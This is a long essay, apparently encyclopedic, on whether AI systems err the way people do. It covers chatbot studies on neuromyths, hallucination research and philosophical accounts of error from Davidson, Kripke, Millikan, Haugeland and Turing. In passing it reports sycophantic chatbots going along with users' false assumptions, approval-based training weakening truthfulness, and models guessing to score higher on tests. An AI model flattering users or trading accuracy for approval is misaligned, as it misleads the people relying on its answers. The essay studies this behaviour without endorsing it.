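# Whether machines can make human mistakes, and whether fallibility makes AI less dangerous

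## What a mistake is, and what is being claimed about machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and people both get things wrong. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about whether their errors are fundamentally the same, and about whether fallibility makes an AI less dangerous. Some hold that machines lack the kind of mind needed to be mistaken in the way a person with a false belief is. Others think that any intelligence will be fallible, and that this is a reason to fear it less. Still others reply that a system can err in ways quite unlike ours and do great harm anyway. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, was already answering a version of this argument in 1950.

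### A teacher and a chatbot

Many teachers believe that pupils learn better when lessons match each pupil's preferred "learning style", such as pictures, sound or movement, but experiments have not supported this. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, cite a survey in which 93% of the British teachers and 96% of the Dutch teachers endorsed the belief. A teacher who holds it may sort the class into types and prepare separate materials for each, and will probably defend the practice if a colleague questions it. If the teacher asks a chatbot for ideas for the visual learners in the class, it might suggest diagrams and colour-coded notes without mentioning that the category is doubtful, so its reply would rest on the same myth. Moeller and Spitzer (2025) report in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* that ChatGPT often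 produced replies of this kind.

The evidence on how chatbots handle such myths gives some reason to doubt that the same thing has gone wrong in both. Richter's team tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, all since replaced by newer models, on twenty myths about the brain and learning. When the researchers asked directly whether each myth was true, the chatbots got 26–27% wrong, against the 40–60% typical of teachers. When they hid the same myths inside a teacher's practical request, and counted an error whenever the reply did not correct the false assumption, the rate rose to 51–66%. Adding an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions lowered it to 14–24%. Teachers do not change their answers so easily. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes a review of 24 articles from 2012 to 2020 in which educators believed 52% of such myths on average, with no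 sign of decline over the period.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, found the same looseness with fifty myths of popular psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Under neutral questions, four models agreed with 8–24% of the myths, while people in an earlier study had believed 51–63%. When the researchers supplied a model-written passage in favour of each myth as background, agreement rose to 65% for one Llama model and 51% for Gemini, though it was only 4% for a newer Llama. Koopman and Zuccon remark that people mostly keep to one point of view on such things; these models could argue for either.

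Not every comparison favours the machines. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that three models made more errors about autism than 178 Spanish participants did, 44.8% against 36.2%. That result deserves little weight, because the human error rate does not match the paper's own item-by-item figures. Those average about 22% agreement with the myths and about 28% failure to agree with the true statements, so the overall rate should lie between 22% and 28%. Even a reliable count of wrong answers would not show whether the teacher and the chatbot have gone wrong in the same way, which can only be learned by looking at what produced the answers.

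### What a language model is

Chatbots of this kind run on large language models. A language model is a program that takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce a reply, the software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good responses to instructions and by rewarding the kinds of replies that human raters prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and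 skills, rather than just adding a filter on top. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the product may add web search, other tools and stored notes.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones that its training text hardly mentions. On the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthday facts in that text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training leaves much of this error in place because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so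 a model scores higher by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models that were right about equally often on one factual test (24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini). o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

Unlike invented birthdays, myths come from people, who wrote them into the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that imitate human text better also imitate its errors better. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces such errors, which fits the lower rates of 2025. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues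 (2025) observe in *Plausibility as Failure* that some writers do not count a falsehood already in the training data as a hallucination error, though it is one under the definition above.

### Four things that can lie behind a wrong answer

A mistake, or error, is an output, judgement or action that is wrong by a standard that applies to it. Whether an answer is a mistake therefore depends on which standard applies. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a rule called quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, "5" is the wrong answer to 68 + 57 for someone who means "plus" and the right one for someone who means "quus".

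Something similar holds for the chatbot. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of ways in which AI systems mislead people, notes that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from describing the world accurately. A model that completes "we only use ten per cent of" with "our brains" may have predicted the text very well, but it has given the user a false answer. Users ask questions to learn the truth, so the answer is a mistake. We can call it one without settling what the machine believes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation, whatever the chatbot believed.

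The cause of the mistake is a further question. Sometimes it is a malfunction, a departure from what the makers of a machine built it to do: a memory cell fails, say, and changes a digit in a bank balance. Nobody built people, but the nearest human counterpart is the patient who looks at a fork after a stroke and can only say "spoon". A hallucinating language model has usually not malfunctioned in this sense, because every part of it works as designed. (Turing's distinction between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion" runs along this line.)

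A false belief is a state that misrepresents the world and guides reasoning and action. The teacher has one. A car's navigation system can be in a similar state if its map still shows a bridge that a flood swept away, so that it plans a route across the river. The map entry misrepresents the world and guides what the system does. Philosophers dispute whether that is enough to make it a belief, and whether anything inside a language model counts as one.

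A faulty inference can start from sound premises. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* reports that the ten-per-cent myth is usually traced to the psychologist William James's remark that we use only a small part of our possible mental and physical resources. Anyone who concludes from this that nine-tenths of the brain lies idle has drawn a conclusion about tissue from a remark about potential. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may mislead some models. Both weights are in the question, so a model that answers "lead" has drawn a bad conclusion from them.

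Some mistakes are slips in execution. A person who knows how to add might forget to carry a digit, then correct the error on a second look. A language model can make the same kind of mistake when it picks tokens partly at random. If the right digit has a probability of 95%, the model will still sometimes produce a wrong one.

Other kinds of error are easily mistaken for slips. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although there is only one. An error that recurs every time is hardly a slip. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", which hides the letters, and a related model that first spelled the word out got the count right.

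Richter and colleagues attribute the chatbot's list of ideas for visual learners to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user assumes. Nothing in the chatbot has broken. A slip is implausible because more than half of such replies go wrong, and a settled false belief looks doubtful because the same chatbots reject most of these myths when asked directly. If Richter and colleagues are right, the problem has less to do with facts than with what the training rewarded.

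A misaligned goal, meaning an aim that differs from what people want of the system, is none of the four. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes the associated worry as one about an AI that pursues, with superhuman competence, a goal its creators did not intend. For example, a video service may want satisfied viewers but build a program that selects whatever keeps people watching. The program can have sound hardware, accurate information about its audience and flawless arithmetic, and still pursue the wrong goal. Its choices are mistakes in the broad sense, because they are wrong by the owners' standard. But repairing its hardware, correcting its facts and improving its inferences would not change its goal, and would probably make the program better at reaching it.

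### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A separate distinction concerns what happens when a task comes round again. Suppose that a packet weighs exactly 100 grams. One kitchen scale reads 110 every time. Another reads 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Each is 10 grams out at every weighing, so the average squared error is 100 for both, but it has a different make-up. Statisticians split it into two parts:

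average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average reading and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. Squared bias plus variance is 100 + 0 for the first scale and 0 + 100 for the second. For a scale that alternated between 104 and 116, it would be 100 + 36. Error that goes the same way each time is systematic, and error that varies from one attempt to the next is random. Weighing the packet twenty times and taking the average removes most of the second scale's error but none of the first's.

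Hägele and colleagues apply this to AI by asking a model the same question at least thirty times. On a multiple-choice test, bias is a tendency to choose the same wrong option, and variance is a tendency to choose different options across attempts. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave look mostly like random error. A model that agreed with the learning-styles myth on every attempt would show systematic error.

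They then treat failures dominated by bias as misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a system can be consistently wrong without pursuing anything. The scale that always reads 110 has no objective. A model may give the same wrong answer thirty times because its training text contained the same myth thirty thousand times. Bias measures only how far the typical answer is from the target, whatever the cause.

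### The claims that run together

People arguing about machine error tend to mix up four claims. The first is that machines cannot make human mistakes. The other three are offered as reasons not to worry: a machine without our kind of mind is no rival to us, a mind that errs cannot be overwhelming, and AI error is no worse than human error, because people err too. Any one of the four could be true while the others are false.

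Even if machines cannot make human mistakes because they have no beliefs to be false, they could still be our rivals. On this view, the program AlphaGo had no beliefs about Go, yet it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 despite losing one of their five games. A program without beliefs could also give ten thousand patients the wrong dose in a morning, which is more harm than one tired nurse could do. Lin makes a related complaint that dismissing language models as parrots understates the risks that come from unreliability, scale and misuse.

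Another possibility is that only minds like ours can be rivals, because a rival must want things and have a picture of the world to act on. That would be reassuring about programs that lack such a mind, but not about a machine that had one. Such a machine would make human mistakes but might outdo us despite them, and a thousand copies of it could all make the same mistake at once.

The claim that a fallible mind cannot overwhelm humanity might also be true on its own. Perhaps any fallible system will eventually make a mistake that lets people stop it. Even then, a machine could believe the same myths we do, a mindless machine could take over someone's trade, and a dosing program could spread a single error to every ward before anyone noticed. None of these would overwhelm humanity, but the dosing error would still do more damage than an ordinary human error.

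Finally, AI errors might be no more frequent, no more harmful and no harder to catch than human errors. Machines could then make the same mistakes we do. Mindless machines could still compete with us. The danger would come from what machines got right, and fallible ones could defeat us, much as armies under fallible generals have conquered countries.

Two of the reasons for calm are also hard to combine. One is that machines lack our fallible sort of mind, and the other is that machines will be as fallible as any mind. Someone who accepts both must use "fallible" in two different senses. That is possible, since a machine might never hold a false belief and still fail often, through malfunctions, bad inferences or slips. But then the reassurance depends on how often and how badly the machine fails, and its lack of a human mind no longer supports the argument.

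## The view that only a mind like ours can be mistaken

A calculator with a broken part can display the wrong total, but some philosophers deny that the calculator is mistaken. They argue that the standard it fails to meet belongs to the people who built it or use it, and that being mistaken requires having a false belief of one's own. These philosophers disagree about what the machine lacks, which matters because engineers might be able to supply some of the missing things but not others.

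### The idea of being wrong

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of his essays, that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food. The poison was simply the stimulus that caused the worm to eat. An observer can see that things have gone badly for the worm, but the worm never classified the poison as edible, so it never classified it wrongly. Davidson would presumably say the same of the car's navigation system, whose map shows a bridge that the flood took away. He writes that a creature could build up a map of its surroundings without any idea that it was a map and that the map might therefore be wrong.

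What is missing, for Davidson, is an understanding that beliefs can be false. Someone who thinks there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none is surprised, and to be surprised is to notice a difference between what one thought and what is the case. He built this into an argument in two earlier essays, "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it from three premises:

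1. Anything that has propositional attitudes (beliefs, desires, fears and the like) has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that anything with propositional attitudes has language. The second premise concerns error, since having the concept of belief means knowing that a belief may be true or false regardless of what one wants. Davidson supports the third with what he calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and, by talking about it, come to see that each has a view of a world that depends on neither of them. According to Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025), a blog summary of the essay, he conceded that he had no direct argument that only language could produce this understanding.

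Davidson also held that having one belief requires having many related ones. Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher, had described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves up a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree around, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree? Does it think of the oak as a tree at all, something that grows, needs water and can burn? Davidson saw no reason to call the dog's state a belief about a tree unless the dog had a good many beliefs of that sort.

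Roskies answers that the premises all look true only if "the concept of belief" changes meaning between them. In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that other people can represent the world wrongly, which children manage on the standard tests at about age four. Yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so the second premise is false. Some psychologists think that less verbal tests show the same understanding in infants of about fifteen months. If they are right, the concept does not need language, and the third premise is false instead.

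In an undemanding sense, having the concept means only registering that the world can differ from how one took it to be. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. If this is surprise, then surprise doesn't require language. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) similarly finds that Davidson's defence of his premises in the essays is too compressed to convince.

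Davidson could reply that an infant's long look is no more a thought about error than the worm's swallowing is a thought about food. This seems fair, but it weakens his argument. He had offered surprise as the observable sign of the concept of belief, and if only spoken surprise counts, that sign gives no independent support to his premise about language. His opponents have a problem too, because if a bare response to mismatch counts as a grasp of error, then some very simple devices grasp error as well as infants. A program can compare what it predicted with what arrives and register the mismatch, and pretraining consists of little else.

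### Words without a world

Chatbots have the language that Malcolm's dog lacked, but they have no contact with the things their words describe. Davidson would not have counted them as thinkers on the strength of their words alone. In a 1990 essay, he discussed Turing's proposal that we judge whether a machine thinks by exchanging typed messages with it. He agreed that sensible replies show that thought is responsible for them at some point, but said the thought may be the programmer's. The interrogator sees only the machine's sentences, not what connects them with things.

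Davidson imagined a person who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, and who has learned to call them "dogs". If he then sees a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. An ordinary speaker who said the same thing would be right, even though the two are disposed to say the same things and differ only in their histories. A computer with a camera might also print "That's a dog" whenever a dog was in range, but if it had never learned anything from dogs, Davidson saw no reason to think it meant anything by the sentence. He therefore wanted the interrogator to watch the machine dealing with objects over time.

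He also required a breadth of knowledge and desires. He argued that a computer that gives the departure time of a flight from Turin to London does not know when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Likewise, he argued that a chess program does not really want to win, because wanting to win involves having other, competing desires.

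Davidson did not rule out thinking machines. He thought that neither a thing's origin nor its material settles whether it can think, and he found no certain reason in principle why an artefact could not believe and desire as a person does. His point about breadth is also a weaker objection to machines now, because a language model that can give the departure time can usually explain what a flight is and where Turin is too. Contact with the world is harder to establish. A text-only model is connected with dogs through what people have written about them, which is how most people are connected with Julius Caesar. Davidson allowed that thoughts can trace back to their objects indirectly, but he thought that the basic cases require dealings with the things themselves, which a model trained only on text has not had.

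In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the point about networks to argue that chatbots have mental states. They start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. Answering implies knowing, they argue, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending, so anyone who accepts the observation should accept that the most capable chatbots have the whole network of mental states. They regard hallucinations as much like human fallibility, and so as no evidence that the network is absent. A follower of Davidson will dispute the initial observation, because whether a chatbot answers a question, or only produces a string that we can use as an answer, depends on whether it means anything by its words, which was already in dispute.

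### A device that answers 115

Saul Kripke's argument would apply even to a machine with a body and a long history. Suppose that a device has given 22 for 12 + 10 and 35 for 21 + 14. Someone enters 68 + 57, and it displays 115. On opening the case we find that it adds each column but never passes a carry to the next. 8 and 7 make 15, so it writes the 5 and drops the 1. 6 and 5 make 11, which it writes out in full. For two-digit numbers with tens digits *a* and *c* and units digits *b* and *d*, the output is

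10 × (*a* + *c*) + the last digit of (*b* + *d*)

For 68 and 57 this gives 10 × 11 + 5 = 115. Whenever the units add up to less than ten, it gives the ordinary sum.

The device has malfunctioned if its maker built an adder and the part that carries has come loose. But if the maker wanted column totals without carrying, it works perfectly, and an output of 125 would have been the fault. Engineers do build circuits that add without carrying. In binary arithmetic this is a standard operation called "exclusive or", used for encryption and for detecting errors in data. A binary adder that has lost its carries may do exactly what a working exclusive-or circuit does, so you can't tell which of the two it is by measuring the currents.

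*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), an essay on Kripke's criticism of the theory that minds are to brains roughly as programs are to computers, explains why we cannot use a machine's idealised diagram to identify its mistakes. Every physical machine departs from its diagram at times, because parts wear out and break. To tell which outputs are breakdowns, we have to idealise the machine's behaviour, which requires already knowing which function it computes.

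Ludwig Wittgenstein saw the difficulty in the 1930s. His example, which Raleigh discusses in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, is the pianola, a piano that plays from holes punched in a roll of paper. We can't say that the holes stand for whatever sounds they produce, because a pianola in bad repair produces hisses and bangs, and nobody thinks the holes stand for those. If we say instead that they stand for what a pianola in good repair would play, we assume a standard of good repair, which is what we were trying to explain.

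Appealing to the maker's intentions would break the circle, since the engineer wanted an adder and 115 is therefore wrong. But this supports those who deny that machines can be mistaken, because it makes the device wrong only by somebody else's standard, like a badly printed ruler.

The engineer's intention is open to the same argument, which Kripke originally made about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who regularly gives answers like 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and keeps getting it wrong, but her dispositions fit addition without carrying, for which 28 is the right answer. Her past sums are finite in number and fit countless functions, and any rule she recites consists of more words whose meaning is open to the same doubt. The philosopher Paul Boghossian points out that the argument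 applies to anything that has content, mental or not. If it shows that no machine is ever mistaken, it also shows that no person is, and that the engineer has no intentions.

To show that people can make mistakes but machines cannot, one would need a fact that settles what people mean and that machines cannot share. The replies to Kripke do not readily supply one. Kripke himself, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposed to stop looking for such a fact. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we may say that someone means addition if we observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with ours. Kripke added that her wrong answers should mostly look like slips in a procedure we share. By that test, 115 is a far better answer to 68 + 57 than 5 is, because anyone who has learned to carry can see what went wrong. Showing that only people can pass the test would take a further argument.

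David Lewis, an American philosopher, thought that some functions are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what we mean. Quaddition, the rule that gives 5 for large numbers, is "worse by a disjunction", since it does one thing in some cases and something else in the rest. That may rule out the answer 5, but it helps less with 115, because adding without carrying is also a uniform procedure. Jared Warren (2020) appeals to what a speaker is stably disposed to answer when she is clear-headed and nothing is interfering. This might explain why an adult who forgets to carry when tired has made a mistake, but Smith and our device drop the carry even when nothing is interfering. Critics add that Warren cannot say which conditions are normal without assuming that the speaker means addition.

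Others hold that meaning is a basic fact which we cannot explain in other terms, which leaves open who or what can mean something. Claudine Verheggen takes this view but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also argues that standards of correctness depend on an awareness that one might be mistaken, and that this awareness can arise only from talking with others about a shared world. On her account, the device that never carries could not mean anything. But her reasons are Davidson's, so a machine that met his conditions could.

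### Cows, and horses on a dark night

Perhaps the standard lies in a state's causal connections with the world. Smoke means fire because fire causes smoke, and some brain state might mean "cow" because cows cause it. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor both hoped to explain meaning in causal terms, but they saw that this idea has difficulty accounting for error. On a dark night, a horse may cause the same state, and the perceiver seems to have mistaken a horse for a cow. But if the state means whatever causes it, it means "cow or horse at night", and the perceiver was right about both the cow and the horse. Any other cause, such as a cow-shaped bush, would become part of the meaning too. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It is the same problem as Smith's sums, and it arises just as much for a camera and a program that labels pictures.

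Fodor's own solution was that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Horses set off the state only because cows do. If cows stopped setting it off, horses would stop too, whereas better night vision would stop horses from setting it off but not cows. So the state means "cow", and it is in error when a horse sets it off. This solution requires neither a maker nor a history, and if it works, it works for cameras as well as for brains. Critics usually object that nobody has explained why the dependence should run in that direction, except by saying that the state already means "cow".

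Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed to function instead. A heart that fails to pump blood fails by a standard that no designer set. Pumping is its function because pumping kept earlier hearts in existence. Millikan stressed that a thing can have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching an egg is still what sperm are for. A theory based on function can therefore distinguish what a thing does from what it is supposed to do, which a purely causal theory could not.

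In "Misrepresentation" (1986) Dretske tried the idea on bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull them down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If they are moved to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. The magnet has misrepresented the direction of safe water if its job was to indicate safe water, but not if its job was only to indicate magnetic north, which it did correctly. Dretske thought that such simple cases leave the matter open, and he put more weight on learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that when an animal learns, an inner state comes to control its behavior because of what the state indicates, and indicating it becomes the state's job. Millikan looked at how the rest of the organism uses the signal. The magnet's pull helped the ancestors of these bacteria only when it was towards safe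 water, so on her view the pull is supposed to indicate safe water.

### Whether training supplies a function

Training seems to be the right kind of history to give a network's internal states functions of their own. It strengthens some states and weakens others according to their effects on the score, so a state present at the end is there because of what it did earlier. Developers choose the score, but shepherds also chose what sheepdogs were bred for, and a sheepdog's sense of smell still has a function of its own. By contrast, an engineer laid out an ordinary calculator's circuits, and no part of it acquired its job through earlier success. If Dretske and Millikan are right, then, a trained network might have standards of its own, while a calculator has only its maker's.

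It is less clear what the function would be. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona describe image-recognition software that identifies cows in pastures and fails on cows at the beach. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stood on grass. A state that responded to cows on grass would have earned the same score as one that responded to cows, so the failure at the beach could be an error or could fall outside the network's function. Millikan's approach suggests asking what explains the score. People attached the label "cow" because there was a cow in the picture, whatever it stood on, so on this view the network errs at the beach. Someone who cares more about what the state actually responded to will disagree. The same disagreement arises over bacteria, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently.

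The uncertainty has more awkward consequences for language models. Pretraining keeps a state if it helps to predict text, so repeating the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains counts as a success. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later training can give a model's states functions that concern the world, because human raters prefer factually correct replies. This seems correct but incomplete. Raters also prefer replies that agree with them, and a state that training kept because it pleased people does not thereby have the function of tracking facts. The standard is clearer when the reward comes from running a program or checking a proof. The same chatbot might therefore be mistaken in the full sense when it gets a calculation wrong, but not when it repeats the myth about the brain.

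Another objection is that these theories make too much depend on history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. The duplicate would seem to recognise his friends and would answer questions in what sounds like English. He concluded that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned anything from anything. Theories of function have the same consequence, since nothing selected the duplicate's states. They would also distinguish between two identical files of model weights if one came from training and the other from a random-number generator that happened to produce the same values. Only the trained model could be in error, though both would print the same words. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to doubt the theories for people as well as for machines.

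### Having something at stake

John Haugeland, an American philosopher of mind, thought that having a function was not enough to make something capable of being mistaken. The sensor in a thermostat has a function, but it makes no difference to the thermostat whether the room is warm. The trouble with artificial intelligence, he wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), is that computers don't give a damn. In the essays collected as *Having Thought* (1998), he connected caring with truth. A chess player who sees a rook move diagonally insists that something is wrong, looks again and puts the piece back. If such things kept happening, she would give up the game. A scientist who gets an impossible reading behaves in much the same way. In Haugeland's view, only something that refuses to accept what should be impossible can be right or wrong about objects at all.

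Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who began as a computer scientist, applied this view to modern systems in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world itself over one's representations of it. He counts machine learning as reckoning. A program may store a patient's dose, but it does not care about the patient. Smith says that existing machines do not judge and doubts that present methods will produce ones that do, though he does not rule out that a machine could.

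An obvious objection is that people can be wrong about things they don't care about. A bored clerk who miscopies an address without a thought still has a false belief about where someone lives. Haugeland's defenders can reply that the clerk cares about plenty of other things, and would soon notice if he were wrong about where he himself lived. That is true, but it weakens the requirement from caring about the question at hand to caring about something.

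How much the requirement excludes depends on what having a stake involves. If it is a matter of conduct, some machines already show part of it. A coding agent, a language model that can run the programs it writes, may find that a test has failed, look for the cause and rewrite its work. It does this because developers trained it to, but people are also taught to check their work. If having a stake means suffering when you are wrong, a chatbot in ordinary use probably has none. But an astronomer with a false belief about a distant galaxy may never suffer for it either. Perhaps Haugeland and Smith are better read as explaining why we cannot hold a machine answerable for what it gets wrong. The tribunal that dealt with Air Canada's chatbot, for example, made the airline pay. The fact that a machine cannot be held answerable is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the doses, but it does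 not show that the program cannot be wrong about them.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the narrower claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, liars care about the truth because they want to hide it, while bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true. Hicks and his colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, where the speaker is unconcerned with the truth but has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce text that looks like human writing. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and fails, whereas a chatbot does the same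 thing when it produces a falsehood as when it produces a truth.

That last point proves less than it seems to. The same visual system gives us accurate sight and optical illusions, and we still count the illusions as errors. Whether a system can be mistaken depends on whether any part of its process tracks the truth, and training can change that. Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, the one that declined more questions also gave far fewer wrong answers. A system that answers more often when it is more likely to be right is doing more than producing plausible text.

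In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues tried to measure the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. They compared the probability a model internally gave a statement with what it then asserted, and found that training on human approval weakened the connection. On this evidence, indifference to truth comes in degrees and depends partly on what developers reward. The measurement also works only if a model has an internal estimate that can differ from its assertions. Experiments on the models' workings would have to show whether such estimates should be called beliefs. If they should, a chatbot could be mistaken even while it was bullshitting, as people sometimes are.

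The word "indifferent" is also ambiguous. A stone is indifferent to truth because it has no attitude to it, while a person who talks bullshit could care about the truth but does not. If chatbots are like the stone, calling them indifferent adds little to Haugeland's charge, but if they are like the person, they have enough of a mind to be mistaken.

### Which machines the arguments exclude

Only Kripke's argument applies to every machine regardless of design, and it also applies to every person. Using it against machines alone requires a further premise about something people have that machines lack. The most developed candidate is Verheggen's, but any machine that learned to talk with people about a world it shared with them would meet its condition too.

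Davidson's conditions exclude timetable computers and chess programs, and probably a language model trained only on text, but not a robot that had learned from things and people over some years. According to the argument from function, a hand-designed calculator has only its maker's standards, while a trained network has its own wherever training rewarded it for being right about the world. It is hardest to say which machines Haugeland's and Smith's requirement excludes. If the requirement concerns conduct, it excludes systems that never check their own work, but if the system itself must have something to lose, it excludes present chatbots and perhaps everything short of an artificial animal. The charge of indifference to truth applies most clearly to models that developers reward for sounding right.

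If one of these arguments is correct, some present machines cannot be mistaken in the way a person can. But if any of them showed that no machine could ever be mistaken in that way, it would also show that no person could.

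## The view that any learning machine will make mistakes like ours

Any mind, whatever it is made of, has to reach conclusions from limited evidence in limited time. On one view, these limits cause mistakes, so a machine that learns and judges under them will make mistakes too. People who hold this view don't have to settle what a false belief is, because they argue that nothing could reach conclusions under these limits without sometimes going wrong.

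### Fair play for the machine

Turing's early remarks on machine error concerned chess. In a 1946 plan for a computer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he wrote that a machine could probably learn to show intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He explained the connection between intelligence and mistakes a year later in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, given to the London Mathematical Society.

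He was answering an argument from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if consistent, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had a related result about machines. Suppose that a machine M takes the description of any machine and answers the question "Will this machine ever print 'Yes'?" We can then build a second machine, D, which runs a copy of M on D's own description and does the opposite of what M answers. D prints "Yes" if M answers "No", and never prints anything if M answers "Yes". Any answer M gives about D is therefore false, so M can avoid error only by never answering. According to the argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods and ought to settle any such question eventually, so minds can do something that machines can't.

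Turing replied that this comparison is unfair. Mathematicians blunder when they try out new techniques, and we let them try again, but we probably wouldn't give the machine a second chance. If we let the machine give wrong answers too, the theorem no longer counts against it. Turing said, "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," but added that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

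In "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing added that the argument from Gödel depends on the machine making no mistakes, and that intelligence does not require this. He illustrated the point with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. When a teacher set the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, the young Gauss is supposed to have written down 483 at once. The numbers rise in equal steps, so he could multiply the average of the first and last, 34.5, by the number of terms, 14. Suppose the teacher then sets 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199, where the numbers would rise by 11 each time if the ninth were 111 instead of 112. A child who uses the cleverer method and misses the exception will answer 1887, while a child who adds the numbers one by one will get the correct answer, 1888.

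The theorem does not quite prove Turing's slogan, because a machine could avoid error by giving no answer whenever it lacked a proof. To conclude that an intelligent machine must make mistakes, one also has to assume that intelligence includes trying methods that might fail. The Gauss story makes this assumption plausible, and outside mathematics few answers can be proved anyway.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, rejects Turing's reply for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a Platonist he believes mathematical truths exist independently of us, and he denies that human error has the significance Turing gave it. He thinks the mind's ability to see unprovable truths requires a process in the brain that no computer could carry out. The logician Martin Davis sides with Turing. Turing's reply removes an argument that people can't be machines, but it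 doesn't prove that they are.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) lists "make mistakes" among the things people say a machine will never do, along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He suggests the critics may mean that perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine in his typed-message test, where an interrogator has to tell it from a person. He answers that a machine programmed for the test would make mistakes on purpose.

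The paper contains an example of such a mistake, although Turing does not comment on it. In a sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets the reply 105621 after about thirty seconds. The right answer is 105721, so whoever did the sum forgot to carry a 1 from the tens to the hundreds.

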